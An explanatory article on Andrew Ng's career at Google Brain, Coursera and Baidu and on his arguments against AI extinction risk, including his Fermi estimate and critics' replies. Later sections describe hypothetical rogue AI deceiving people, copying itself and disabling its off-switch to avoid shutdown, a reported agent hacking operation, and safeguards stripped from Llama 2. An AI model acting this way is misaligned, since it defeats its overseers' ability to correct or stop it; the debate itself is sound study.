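# Andrew Ng's departure from Google Brain and rejection of AI existential risk

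## From Google Brain to Coursera and Baidu

Andrew Ng (born 1976) is a British-American computer scientist and entrepreneur. He taught machine learning at Stanford University, helped found the research project Google Brain in 2011 and the online-education company Coursera in 2012, and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu from 2014 to 2017. He is also one of the best-known AI researchers to reject the warning that AI could destroy humanity. In 2015, he compared worrying about this to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

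An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Ng mostly addresses extinction. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. People who warn of catastrophe tend to fear a misaligned superintelligence, since humans might be unable to stop or correct it.

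Ng's work at Google ended when he turned to putting university courses online. This was more than a decade before Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, left the company in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, so the two departures are not comparable.

### How Google Brain began

Early in 2011 Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, ran into Ng in a small kitchen on the Google campus. Ng told him about Project Marvin, an internal effort to experiment with neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units loosely modelled on brain cells and trained by adjusting the strength of the connections between the units. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Google Brain*, Dean joined in his "20 percent time", the part of the week Google let engineers spend on projects they chose themselves. Dean then brought in the researcher Greg Corrado, and Ng invited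 Quoc Le, one of his graduate students. The project was part of Google X, the company's secretive laboratory for ambitious long-term projects, and was later named Google Brain.

Most neural networks in use in 2011 had between 1 and 10 million connections, according to *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012), and the Google Brain team suspected that much larger ones would be significantly more accurate. The project also had a commercial aim. *Brain*, X's own account of the project, describes a team trying to get machine learning out of the lab and into everyday products much faster.

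The team also wanted to avoid relying on labelled pictures. To build a program that distinguishes cars from motorcycles, engineers would normally collect tens of thousands of pictures and label each one by hand. Labelling is slow and labelled pictures are scarce, but the web is full of unlabelled ones. If a network could learn something useful from those, Google had plenty to train it on.

### The 2012 experiment

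The test of both ideas became famous as the "cat" experiment, though cats were a small part of it. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used one unlabeled frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, shrunk to 200 by 200 pixels. The frames were random, so X's account is wrong that the team fed the network pictures of cats. Dean, Corrado and Ng were among the eight authors.

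The network was an autoencoder, which means that its training task was to turn each image into an internal code and then rebuild the image from that code. It had three identical stages, one on top of another. In each stage, a first layer of units looked for patterns in small patches, 18 pixels square. A second layer pooled the responses of neighbouring units, so that a pattern still registered if it shifted slightly. A third evened out differences in contrast. That makes nine layers in all. At each stage, training adjusted the connections to make the following sum as small as possible:

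reconstruction error + 0.1 × sparsity penalty

The error term is large when the code loses information about the image. The penalty term is large when many groups of units respond at once, so it pushes the network towards codes in which only a few do. Neither term contains anything about faces or cats.

The network had about one billion connections, at least ten times as many as other large networks in the literature. No single computer could handle it comfortably, so the team split each copy of the network across 169 machines and trained five copies at the same time on different parts of the data. The copies sent their adjustments to a central set of servers without waiting for one another, so one slow machine didn't hold up the rest. Training took three days on 1,000 computers with 16 processor cores each.

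Le and colleagues then looked for single units, or "neurons", that responded to particular things. They tested for faces with 37,000 images, 13,026 of which showed a face. A program that always answered "no face" would be right 64.8% of the time. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 74% for the best of 100,000 simple image filters. When the team removed every training image in which standard software detected a face and trained the network again, the best neuron fell to 72.5%, no better than the simple filters. This control is the most convincing part of the paper because it ties the face detector to the faces the network had seen rather than to a general property of large networks.

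The best cat neuron scored about 75% and the best human-body neuron about 77%, on test sets where always answering "no" would again score 64.8%. The celebrated cat detector was therefore rather modest. Although the network was trained without labels, the researchers used labelled images to find the detector, testing every neuron on them and reporting the best.

A more practical test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Le and colleagues took a network that had already learned from unlabelled images and trained it further with labels to sort photographs into some 22,000 categories. It got 15.8% right, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result and under 0.005% for random guessing. Dean and Ng announced this "70 percent relative improvement" in June 2012 and credited it to unlabelled data. But in the paper's own comparison, the same network reached 13.6% with no unlabelled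 training, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from elsewhere, presumably the size and design of the network. On an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, the gain did come from the unlabelled images. The network scored 19.2% with them and 16.1% without them, slightly below the previous record of 16.7%.

The lesson about scale was the valuable one for Google, since few organisations had as many computers or as much data. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), the result persuaded the company to invest heavily in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Google moved the Brain software into products, hired specialists and bought start-ups. X lists Google Translate, Android's speech recognition, photo search and YouTube's recommendations among the products that came to use Brain's technology. In an interview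 with Fortune (2018), Ng called the project "arguably the single biggest force" in making Google a great AI company.

### When Ng left Google

In May 2014 Baidu announced that it had hired Ng, and much of the press got the story slightly wrong by reporting that he came directly from Google. Sterling, in *Baidu Hires Andrew Ng, Google's Lead "Brain"*, wrote that Baidu had "stolen away" the head of Google's deep learning project. Davis (2014) wrote that Baidu had hired away Google's top scientist in the field, although the headline, *Baidu gets ex-Google scientist Ng in race for AI research*, was correct. Two months later VentureBeat still reported that Baidu had hired Ng "away from Google". Other outlets were more careful. South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google Brain head Andrew Ng to lead Baidu's artificial intelligence drive* described Ng as "once head of Google Brain", and *China's Baidu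 scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014) introduced him as "former Google".

Ng's announcement, *A personal message from Co-founder Andrew Ng*, is a letter to Coursera's users about stepping back from daily work at the company. It does not mention Google. Ng had been running Coursera, an education company, for about two years.

Ng was probably never an ordinary Google employee. On the cat paper, six of the eight authors gave Google e-mail addresses, while Ng and Le gave Stanford ones. Google's June 2012 post about the experiment lists Ng as "Visiting Faculty". The page gives Dean a job title from years later, so someone has edited it since, but the description of Ng can hardly refer to any other period. He was a visiting Stanford professor, which may be why there is so little record of his departure.

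The events around Ng's departure are easier to date. Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Daphne Koller founded Coursera in 2012. Late that year, by X's account, the Brain team moved out of the laboratory and into Google proper. In a note reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Expand Knowledge Graph Through Hire Of Geoffrey Hinton* (2013), Hinton described spending several months of the previous summer at Google, working with Jeff Dean and a group of scientists and engineers. University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced on March 12, 2013 that Google had bought DNNresearch, the company Hinton had set up with two graduate students, and he joined Google through that acquisition. Hinton's naming of Dean as his colleague is what one would expect if Ng had already left, but it does not prove that he had.

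The usual dates for Ng's work at Google, 2011 to 2012, remain credible, although the exact day his appointment ended is unclear. In January 2014, MIT Technology Review counted him among the people Google had "lured from academia into full-time or part-time roles". This is weak evidence that he was still there, because the wording covers past recruits as well as current ones.

### The reasons for the moves

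Ng seems to have made no public statement in 2012 about leaving Google. The closest thing to an explanation is the success of his online teaching. In 2011 he opened his Stanford machine learning course to anyone online, and 104,000 people took it. He wrote in the 2014 letter that the course "led to the founding of Coursera", which he joined to bring such courses to the world.

By the time Ng moved to Baidu, Coursera had grown to 7.5 million learners and had a new chief executive, Rick Levin. Ng wrote that with online courses "healthy and growing" he planned to spend more time on AI and machine learning, which he called his roots. Koller gave a similar account in EdSurge's *Coursera Co-founder Changes Course* (2014), saying that the leadership team had deliberately taken over some of Ng's daily duties and that he would stay on as chairman. Kai Yu, a friend who ran Baidu's deep learning lab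 in Beijing, had urged Ng to join, and Sterling, citing Wired, mentions several meetings with Baidu executives over the previous year. Another draw was Baidu's plan to spend $300 million over five years on a new Silicon Valley lab and an adjoining development office.

There is no evidence that AI safety played any part in Ng's departure from Google or his move to Baidu. Neither the letter nor Koller's statement mentions it. It was Sterling, not Ng, who wrote that the arrival of AI able to learn on its own would be "both an awesome and frightening moment". An omission from a farewell letter is weak evidence by itself. Ng's next move is stronger evidence, because someone who had left Google out of fear of AI would hardly have joined one of its rivals to build more powerful AI.

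### Baidu and after

Jue (2014) reported in *Baidu, Chinese Internet company, hires Stanford artificial intelligence professor Andrew Ng* that Ng, on leave from Stanford, took charge of Baidu's research in Beijing and in Sunnyvale, California, a few minutes from Google's headquarters. Adam Coates, a longtime collaborator from Stanford, ran the Sunnyvale lab. The year before, Coates had led a Stanford team that roughly matched the Google Brain network for about $20,000, a fiftieth of the cost, by using ordinary graphics chips in place of Google's thousand computers. The new lab continued the work of the cat experiment. MIT Technology Review described its main goal as software that learns without labelled examples, and its nearer aims included phones that recognise speech as well as people do. Ng said he would focus on projects that could significantly affect the lives of at least 100 million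 people.

Dario Amodei, who worked on speech recognition at the lab in 2014 and 2015, later took the opposite view from Ng on AI risk. He co-founded Anthropic, an AI company whose leaders warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

Ng announced his resignation from Baidu in March 2017, and SiliconANGLE reported that he would leave at the end of April. Fortune's *Baidu Chief Scientist Andrew Ng Resigns from China Search Giant* (2017) reported that he had spent three years leading the company's push into AI and augmented reality. By the end he ran an AI group of about 1,300 people. According to Axios' *AI expert Andrew Ng steps down from China's Baidu* (2017), he wrote that the task of pioneering AI "cannot be done by any single company", and said little about his plans. Safety does not appear among the reasons for this departure either. Axios also noted that Baidu had hired Qi Lu, formerly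 of Microsoft, as company president two months earlier, though it is unclear whether the two events were related.

Ng's first new venture was DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build AI systems. *Andrew Ng's Next Trick* describes its deep learning course as the first of three projects he planned to launch through the start-up. He then started LandingAI, which helps other businesses adopt AI. In January 2018, he announced AI Fund, with $175 million to invest in new companies.

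These roles give Ng a financial interest in the policy debate, because rules on AI developers could raise costs for the start-ups he backs or limit the models available to them. That interest is not evidence for or against his arguments. On April 11, 2024, Amazon, which sells computing power for AI and access to AI models, announced that Ng had joined its board. California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, the AI safety bill that he spent much of that summer opposing.

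## Ng's case against AI extinction risk

In March 2015, ten months after Baidu announced his appointment, Ng gave an interview about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI. He said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the "same reason that I don't ...", as quoted in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Overpopulation and pollution might well be killing people on a colonised Mars centuries from now, he said, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

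### The Mars comparison

Ng argued that dangerous AI is very distant, "hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", though he added that he did not know. He also argued that there is no realistic path to it from today's software, and that nobody can usefully work on the problem yet.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A danger could be centuries away and still be worth studying now, or it could be close even though researchers have no useful way to work on it. Overpopulation on Mars is a clever example because all three claims are plainly true of it: nobody lives on Mars, no existing rocket could take a population there, and a town planner would not know how to start preparing. Ng's practical conclusion depends on the claim about usefulness. He said that evil AI was too far away for him to know how to "productively work on that", not that it was impossible.

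Most of Ng's evidence concerned the lack of a path to human-level AI. The interviewer asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, given steadily faster computers. Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now", citing machine translation between English and Chinese. The systems of 2015 had processed nearly every parallel text in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that material. Ng concluded that people must learn in a very different way. This was a good reason to doubt that more text and faster computers would be enough with the algorithms of the time. It did not show how long better algorithms would take, and the interviewer pointed out that Ng had not answered the question about 40 years.

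Ng also distinguished intelligence from sentience. He said computers were becoming more intelligent, in the sense that they could recognise speech or steer cars, but most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to consciousness. This distinction is more relevant to the fear of an AI that turns "evil", which suggests ill will, than to misalignment, which requires none. By 2023 Ng was arguing mainly against fears of misalignment and had stopped talking about evil.

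Ng's bigger worry in 2015 was jobs. He thought smart machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields, much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng did not object to committees studying the danger but did not want to sit on one. He expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years. To reduce the harm, he suggested a basic income or, since the United States might not be ready for that, paying people to study.

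In 2016, Ng made another version of this argument on the question-and-answer site Quora. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared worrying about "evil superintelligence" to worrying about overpopulation on Mars when "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". As new evidence that there was no clear path to superintelligence, he wrote that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning. This method trains AI on examples that people have labelled, so the supply of labels limited what AI could do. The Google Brain team had tried to get around this limit with its cat experiment. Ng hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data but admitted that nobody could predict when one would come.

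Neither of the 2016 versions mentions hundreds of years. Ng kept the claim about the missing path and added a complaint that fear was already leading policy makers to spend resources on a "phantom".

### "I just don't get it"

ChatGPT brought this debate to a wider audience. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'* reported Ng's reply on Twitter: "I have to admit, I don't get it." He accepted that AI posed risks such as bias, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power, but he could not see how it would lead to extinction. He promised to look into it and asked his followers for their arguments.

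Over the following months Ng sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how it could happen. He described the results on October 25, 2023, in a letter to readers of The Batch, the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI. According to The Batch's *Feel the Fear! AI Turns Deadly, Data Disappears, Criminals Clone Voices*, some feared that a malicious person would use AI to build a bioweapon. Others thought an AI system might inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that they amounted to "it could happen", and that he could not prove it wouldn't, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't attract aliens who wipe us out.

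Ng's 2015 argument about Mars gave reasons for thinking the danger remote. In 2023 he no longer mentioned it and instead put the burden of proof on the people who were worried. On this view, until someone describes a specific and plausible route to extinction, the mere possibility is no better a guide to policy than the aliens are.

Ng gave further examples of the harm done by fear of AI. He reported that high school students taking courses from Kira Learning, a company in which his AI Fund invests, had said they were apprehensive about AI because they did not want to be part of human extinction. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but it is plausible that fear of extinction could put students off AI. In a later letter, *Why People Don't Trust AI and What to Do About It*, he also pointed to economic costs, citing the local protests that ended Google's plan for a data center in Indiana.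 He acknowledged that communities object to data centers for reasons other than a dislike of AI.

### Who gains from fear

In the October 2023 letter, Ng also made an early version of an argument he has repeated since. He wrote that some people who warn of extinction are sincere, but others profit from doing so. According to Ng, individuals get attention and speaking fees, non-profits raise money to fight "the phantoms that they've conjured", and legislators attract donations by acting tough on technology companies.

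Ng mainly criticized large companies that would rather not compete with open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023) quotes an interview he gave that month to the Australian Financial Review. He said such companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" and that the resulting proposals to license AI were a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation.

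Ng gave his fullest account of these motives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch. He described how a company can impress investors by saying its technology is powerful enough to destroy the world, and then present its own product as the safe one. He also described a slower process, in which someone gives a mild warning, receives praise, gives a stronger one, and eventually feels bound to stay consistent with what they have already said. This requires no lying, so it is compatible with Ng's view that many people who worry about AI are sincere.

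If Ng is right about the incentives, alarm could spread among well-informed people even if the danger were imaginary, so the number of alarmed experts is weaker evidence that the danger is real. The incentives do not show that the danger is imaginary, however. Ng more or less conceded this in the same letter, writing that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about "substantive issues ultimately carry the most weight".

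### The Fermi estimate

Ng made his most substantive argument before four US senators in December 2023, at a forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he wrote, "In the case of extinction risk, I just don't get it". He added that he had spoken with many of the leading people who were worried and still saw no plausible path to extinction.

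Ng started from the premise that people are bad at judging very small probabilities. He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who observed that anyone asked about the chance of a tsunami hitting California will picture tsunamis and guess too high. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.0001%, most people will guess higher. Ng saw little value in averaging AI scientists' opinions because they are prone to the same error.

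He instead proposed a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation made by splitting an unknown quantity into steps, guessing a value for each and multiplying the guesses. He listed three steps for an AI takeover that kills everyone within the next 100 years.

| Step | Ng's estimate | Ng's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | less than 1 in 1,000 | Advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm |
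| Other leading systems fail to identify it, raise the alarm or stop it | less than 1 in 100 | Companies, universities and the wider society are getting better at identifying AI risks |
| The rogue system gains the ability to kill every human | less than 1 in 100 | This probably means making Earth uninhabitable, and safeguards surround the tools that could do it, such as nuclear weapons |

The product is:

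1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

If the chance is the same every century, the average wait for extinction by this route is 10 million centuries, or one billion years. One in 10 million is an upper limit, because Ng gave each estimate as "less than" a given figure.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if the later ones are conditional. The 1 in 100 for the other systems has to be the chance that they fail once a leading system has gone rogue, and the 1 in 100 for gaining the means has to be the chance that a rogue system succeeds when nobody has stopped it. Ng did not say the figures were conditional, but that is the natural reading.

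Ng said the calculation was "a hypothetical one to illustrate the process", not a definitive answer. He called some of his assumptions debatable, including that an AI able to wipe out humanity would be one of the top systems. The figure also covers only one scenario. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, was therefore too quick to report that Ng had put the odds of AI causing human extinction at roughly one in 10 million. Ng did assert that the risk of the takeover scenario was "vanishingly small", whatever a more careful study might find.

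Ng's method is arguably more useful than the number it produced, because anyone who thinks the risk is high has to say which step he got wrong and by how much, rather than argue over whether extinction "could happen". He wanted government agencies with technical expertise to make such estimates properly and to count the catastrophes AI might prevent as well as those it might cause, since it might help with pandemics and climate change. He also compared AI to electricity and the internet, which are general-purpose technologies, meaning they have very many uses. He wrote that earlier waves of such technologies brought fears that turned out to be unjustified, although he granted that social media had done real harm.

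### The nuclear war test

Ng had some evidence of his own for the claim that advanced systems are intelligent enough not to pick a murderous goal. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, a letter from the week after the forum, Ng (2023) described trying "to get GPT-4 to kill us all".

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, let developers give it functions, which are actions it could choose to trigger in other software. Ng gave it a function that would supposedly start a global thermonuclear war. He told the model to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans were their biggest cause. Nuclear war would be an effective choice for a model that pursued this goal with no regard for anything else. Ng tried many different wordings, but GPT-4 never called the function. It chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

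Ng gave much of the credit for such behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. He concluded that a misaligned AI was very unlikely to wipe out humanity by accident while pursuing an "innocent but poorly specified goal".

Ng's test was small and informal. He used one model and one forbidden action, which was obviously catastrophic, and he did not say how many attempts he made. The result still counts against the old story of a literal-minded machine that destroys humanity because nobody told it not to.

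### Bioweapons and cyberattacks

Ng took deliberate misuse more seriously. In the same letter, he called it the main doomsday risk that "deserves more study" and gave bioweapons as his chief example.

His argument here rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a partial improvement can speed up a whole task. Suppose a tool makes a share p of the work s times faster. The effort that remains, as a fraction of the original, is:

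(1 − p) + p/s

Making a bioweapon involves planning, experiments, manufacture and an attack, and Ng had seen no evidence that AI would greatly speed up the whole process. If AI helps with 10% of the work, even an infinitely fast AI leaves the other 90% to do. In the Senate statement he compared using AI to make a bioweapon to asking ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal. The advice to find a good coach and train hard is sound, but winning remains very difficult. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree that a bioweapon would be hard to make even with AI.

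The 10% was only an illustration, so the conclusion depends on how many of the steps AI can help with. Ng suggested he might be wrong if AI exposed specialised procedures that were not publicly known, in which case developers should keep that material out of the training data. He also wanted companies that manufacture biological organisms to screen their customers more carefully. He expected an early warning, because well-funded pharmaceutical companies would probably be able to create many new cures quickly and cheaply before a terrorist group with few resources could create a capable pathogen.

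Ng argued that AI that makes security flaws easier to find gives defenders the advantage against cyberattacks. Anyone can inspect open-source software for flaws, and some of it is very secure because programmers patch those flaws quickly. He worried about attackers with more resources than their targets, such as a hostile state using advanced AI to find weaknesses in a regional bank that the bank could not find itself. He proposed investing more in AI-based defences and having the government spread good security practice.

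### Ng's position in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Ng addressed the broader hype about artificial general intelligence. An 18-year-old had written to him, worried that AI would leave no meaningful work by the time he graduated. In The Batch's *Safer and Sexier Chatbots, Better Images Through Reasoning* (2025), Ng wrote that he had reassured him there would be plenty to do "for decades". The following month, *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans anytime soon* (2025) presented the same message to a wider audience.

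Ng defines general AI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. According to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng: Big AI labs are fear-mongering to shape regulation* (2026), a short summary of a long video interview, his examples of what AI still could not do included writing a PhD thesis and learning to drive in an unfamiliar place with a few minutes' practice. The driving example makes the same point as the 2015 translation argument, that people need far less experience than machines do.

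At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, where he shared the stage with Geoffrey Hinton and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, Ng attributed the human advantage over AI to context. He said people have decades of conversations and observations to draw on, and he saw no plausible way for AI to close that gap "for many decades". Buntz (2026) reported in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Ng acknowledged the cybersecurity risks but objected to the story that AI is "becoming a separate species that could take over the world". This objection is probably the closest he now comes to his earlier point about sentience.

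In 2015 and 2016, Ng treated job loss as the real problem and killer robots as a distraction from it. In *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (The Batch, May 2026), he rejected predictions of mass unemployment, citing strong hiring of software engineers and US unemployment of 4.3%. He still accepted that AI was changing people's work in stressful ways. But he now argued that AI companies have an incentive to warn of mass unemployment, as they do of extinction, because a technology that can replace many employees must be very valuable.

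The argument from incentives has grown in the same period. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) said that he respected people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He objected to organisations that test which messages will turn the public against AI. He cited a study by a British group in which warnings of extinction largely failed to alarm people, and he wrote that "our community beat it back". The study is evidence about which messages persuade people and has no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

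In June, The Batch's *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* criticised Anthropic and the US government for displays of power. Anthropic had changed the rules for using its Fable model, and the government had then restricted exports of Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos. Ng wrote that Anthropic had used "'safety' arguments to hinder potential competitors".

By September, AI extinction was back in the news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher, who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, had drawn more than 110 million views. Ng responded in a Bloomberg TV interview published on September 17, calling warnings of existential risk "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again. Constantin,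 whose outlet had looked into the wave of posts that followed the resignation, found that they resulted from imitation rather than coordination.

Constantin also observed, fairly, that Ng's wording had barely changed in three years, though it has changed considerably over eleven. Ng no longer mentions hundreds or thousands of years, poor translations or the shortage of labelled data. He still claims that there is no plausible path from current AI to human extinction, but he now mainly cites the good behaviour of trained models, the safeguards around dangerous tools and the vagueness of the alternatives.

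## The critics' replies and the points of disagreement

Ng and his critics disagree about when work on existential risk from AI should start, how to estimate the risk, how much the good behaviour of today's models proves, and why so many people in the industry warn about it. Their dispute is mostly about future systems, since in 2023 they agreed that existing AI was not about to kill everyone. The Senate forum that received Ng's Fermi estimate also heard from Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In his *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), Bourgon called extinction the most likely outcome if developers build such AI before they know how to align it, but he accepted that the systems of the day posed no existential threat.

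### Russell's reply to the Mars comparison

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had answered the Mars comparison by January 2017. In *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), the slides for a talk, he wrote that AI research was more like spending billions on moving humanity to Mars "with no plan for what to breathe". He gave the full argument in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*.

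Russell's main argument is that if a danger is T years away and preparing for it takes L years, work has to start within T − L years. When nobody knows L, it is safer to start at once. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin preparing. Bourgon thought that alignment might take several generations of research, in which case even a danger a century away would leave little time.

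Russell also thought the comparison was false because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments were already putting huge resources into more capable AI.

None of this depends on the danger being close. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell had made that point in 2016 in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, their MIT Technology Review reply to another sceptic, Oren Etzioni. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote is weak evidence, since nobody collects the cases in which a dismissive expert turned out to be right.

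The best defence of Ng is that he only said he did not know how to work on the problem productively. A commenter made it at the time in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"). The asteroid example does not really answer this defence, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and engineers know roughly what they would have to do to it, whereas in 2015 nobody knew how a dangerous AI would be built.

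Some people were finding things to do, however. Russell's 2017 slides include a result about off-switches. Suppose a robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a person, U. If the robot simply acts, the expected value is E[U]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it leaves the decision to the person, who will stop it only when U is negative, the expected value is:

E[max(U, 0)]

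Leaving the decision to the person is never worth less than the other two options. If U is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting is worth 1 on average and leaving the decision to the person is worth 5. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to leave its off-switch alone, while a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable it.

This result has not solved the problem, because developers did not build that kind of robot. By the time of the Senate forum, Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, was describing language models that learn to imitate people and whose objectives nobody can determine. So Ng had a point, since some early safety research was about machines unlike those developers later built. But reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ng credits for much of GPT-4's good behaviour, owes a lot to a 2017 paper by AI safety researchers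 at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, who had worked at Ng's Baidu lab. Ng's own case therefore relies on some of this safety work, which makes it hard to maintain that nobody could do useful work on the problem.

Ng's 2015 premises about how far machines were from human ability have held up less well. His main example was translation, and by December 2023 Russell was listing machine translation among the tasks at which AI was roughly as good as people. The shortage of labelled data did not stop progress either, since language models learn mostly from ordinary text. Ng was right that people learn from far less, and Russell noted that these models have absorbed thousands of times more text than any human being, but the method worked despite this inefficiency.

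By 2026 the gap had narrowed much further. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, kept up a coordinated hacking operation for days. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) also mentions an OpenAI breakthrough that year on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. These examples make "hundreds of years" look like a poor guess now, although neither shows that AI can do everything a person can.

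Russell told the senators that it is far better to prepare early and have time to spare than to prepare too late. Whether that is true depends on what the preparation involves. Ng's objection is weak against funding a few hundred researchers, which costs very little, but stronger against laws that restrict what developers can build.

### Reworking the Fermi estimate

Each later figure in Ng's estimate must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The second figure is therefore the chance that a system would escape notice after it had already gone rogue despite its developers' efforts. Such a system is likely to be unusually capable or unusually good at hiding its aims.

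Two of the other statements to the forum explain why the steps are linked, although neither mentions Ng's estimate. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that a system with undesirable goals could deceive people, acquire resources, form coalitions with other AIs and copy itself to avoid being shut down. Russell gives a similar list. Deceiving people helps a rogue system get past the second step, and resources and allies help it with the third.

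The table shows how much this could matter. The illustrative figures are guesses and are no better founded than Ng's.

| Step | Ng's figure | Illustrative figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading system goes rogue | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 times |
| Other systems fail to stop it | 1 in 100 | 50% | 50 times |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | 1 in 100 | 10% | 10 times |
| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 times |

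Most of the increase comes from the two later steps. Someone who accepts Ng's 1 in 1,000 for the first step but changes the other two still gets 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times his result. Because a few plausible changes move the result this far, the calculation can't support the claim that the risk is "vanishingly small" or show that it is large.

Ng's estimate also leaves out some ways AI could lead to disaster. Bengio describes organisations gradually handing decisions to AI because their competitors do, until people lose control even though no single system has gone rogue. He also worries that someone might deliberately tell a powerful AI to make its own survival its main goal.

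Ng's supporters can say that the second step should get easier for the defence, because the other leading systems will be more capable too. Bengio partly agrees. He proposed several publicly funded laboratories in different democracies so that, if one system went rogue, the others could help defend humanity. But he thinks governments have to build this protection, while Ng expects it to come largely from progress already under way.

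The sceptics' case is strongest on the third step. Although he is a critic of the AI companies, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligence with a motive would kill every person. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt he knows of, but finds it unconvincing on this point. Ng made the same complaint in 2023.

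One reply is that nobody needs to know the moves to predict the winner. Russell compares switching off a superintelligence to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares", meaning that it is easy to say and the opponent will have thought of it. But Go players start roughly level, whereas humanity would start with the power stations, the factories and the weapons, and a weak player with a large enough head start can beat a strong one. The two sides' most important disagreement is probably over how large a head start intelligence can overcome, and neither has a good way to measure this.

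### The behaviour of current systems

Ng based the first figure on his view that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. Russell rejects the idea that greater intelligence brings better goals. He writes that making a self-driving car a better driver does not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

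The thesis is about what is possible, and Ng can reply that language models do not get their goals at random, because they learn from human writing and developers then train them on human ratings. Russell himself expected imitation to produce human-like objectives, but he pointed out that people have many goals we would not want in a powerful machine.

Bengio's objection is a bigger problem for Ng. Training rewards good behaviour, but nobody can yet verify which goals it leaves in the model. One model might have learned to avoid harm and another to do whatever earns a high rating. Both would refuse to start a nuclear war in a test like the one Ng gave GPT-4, so the result wouldn't show which goal a model had learned. Bengio added that other people can undo the training. Researchers had removed the protections from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars.

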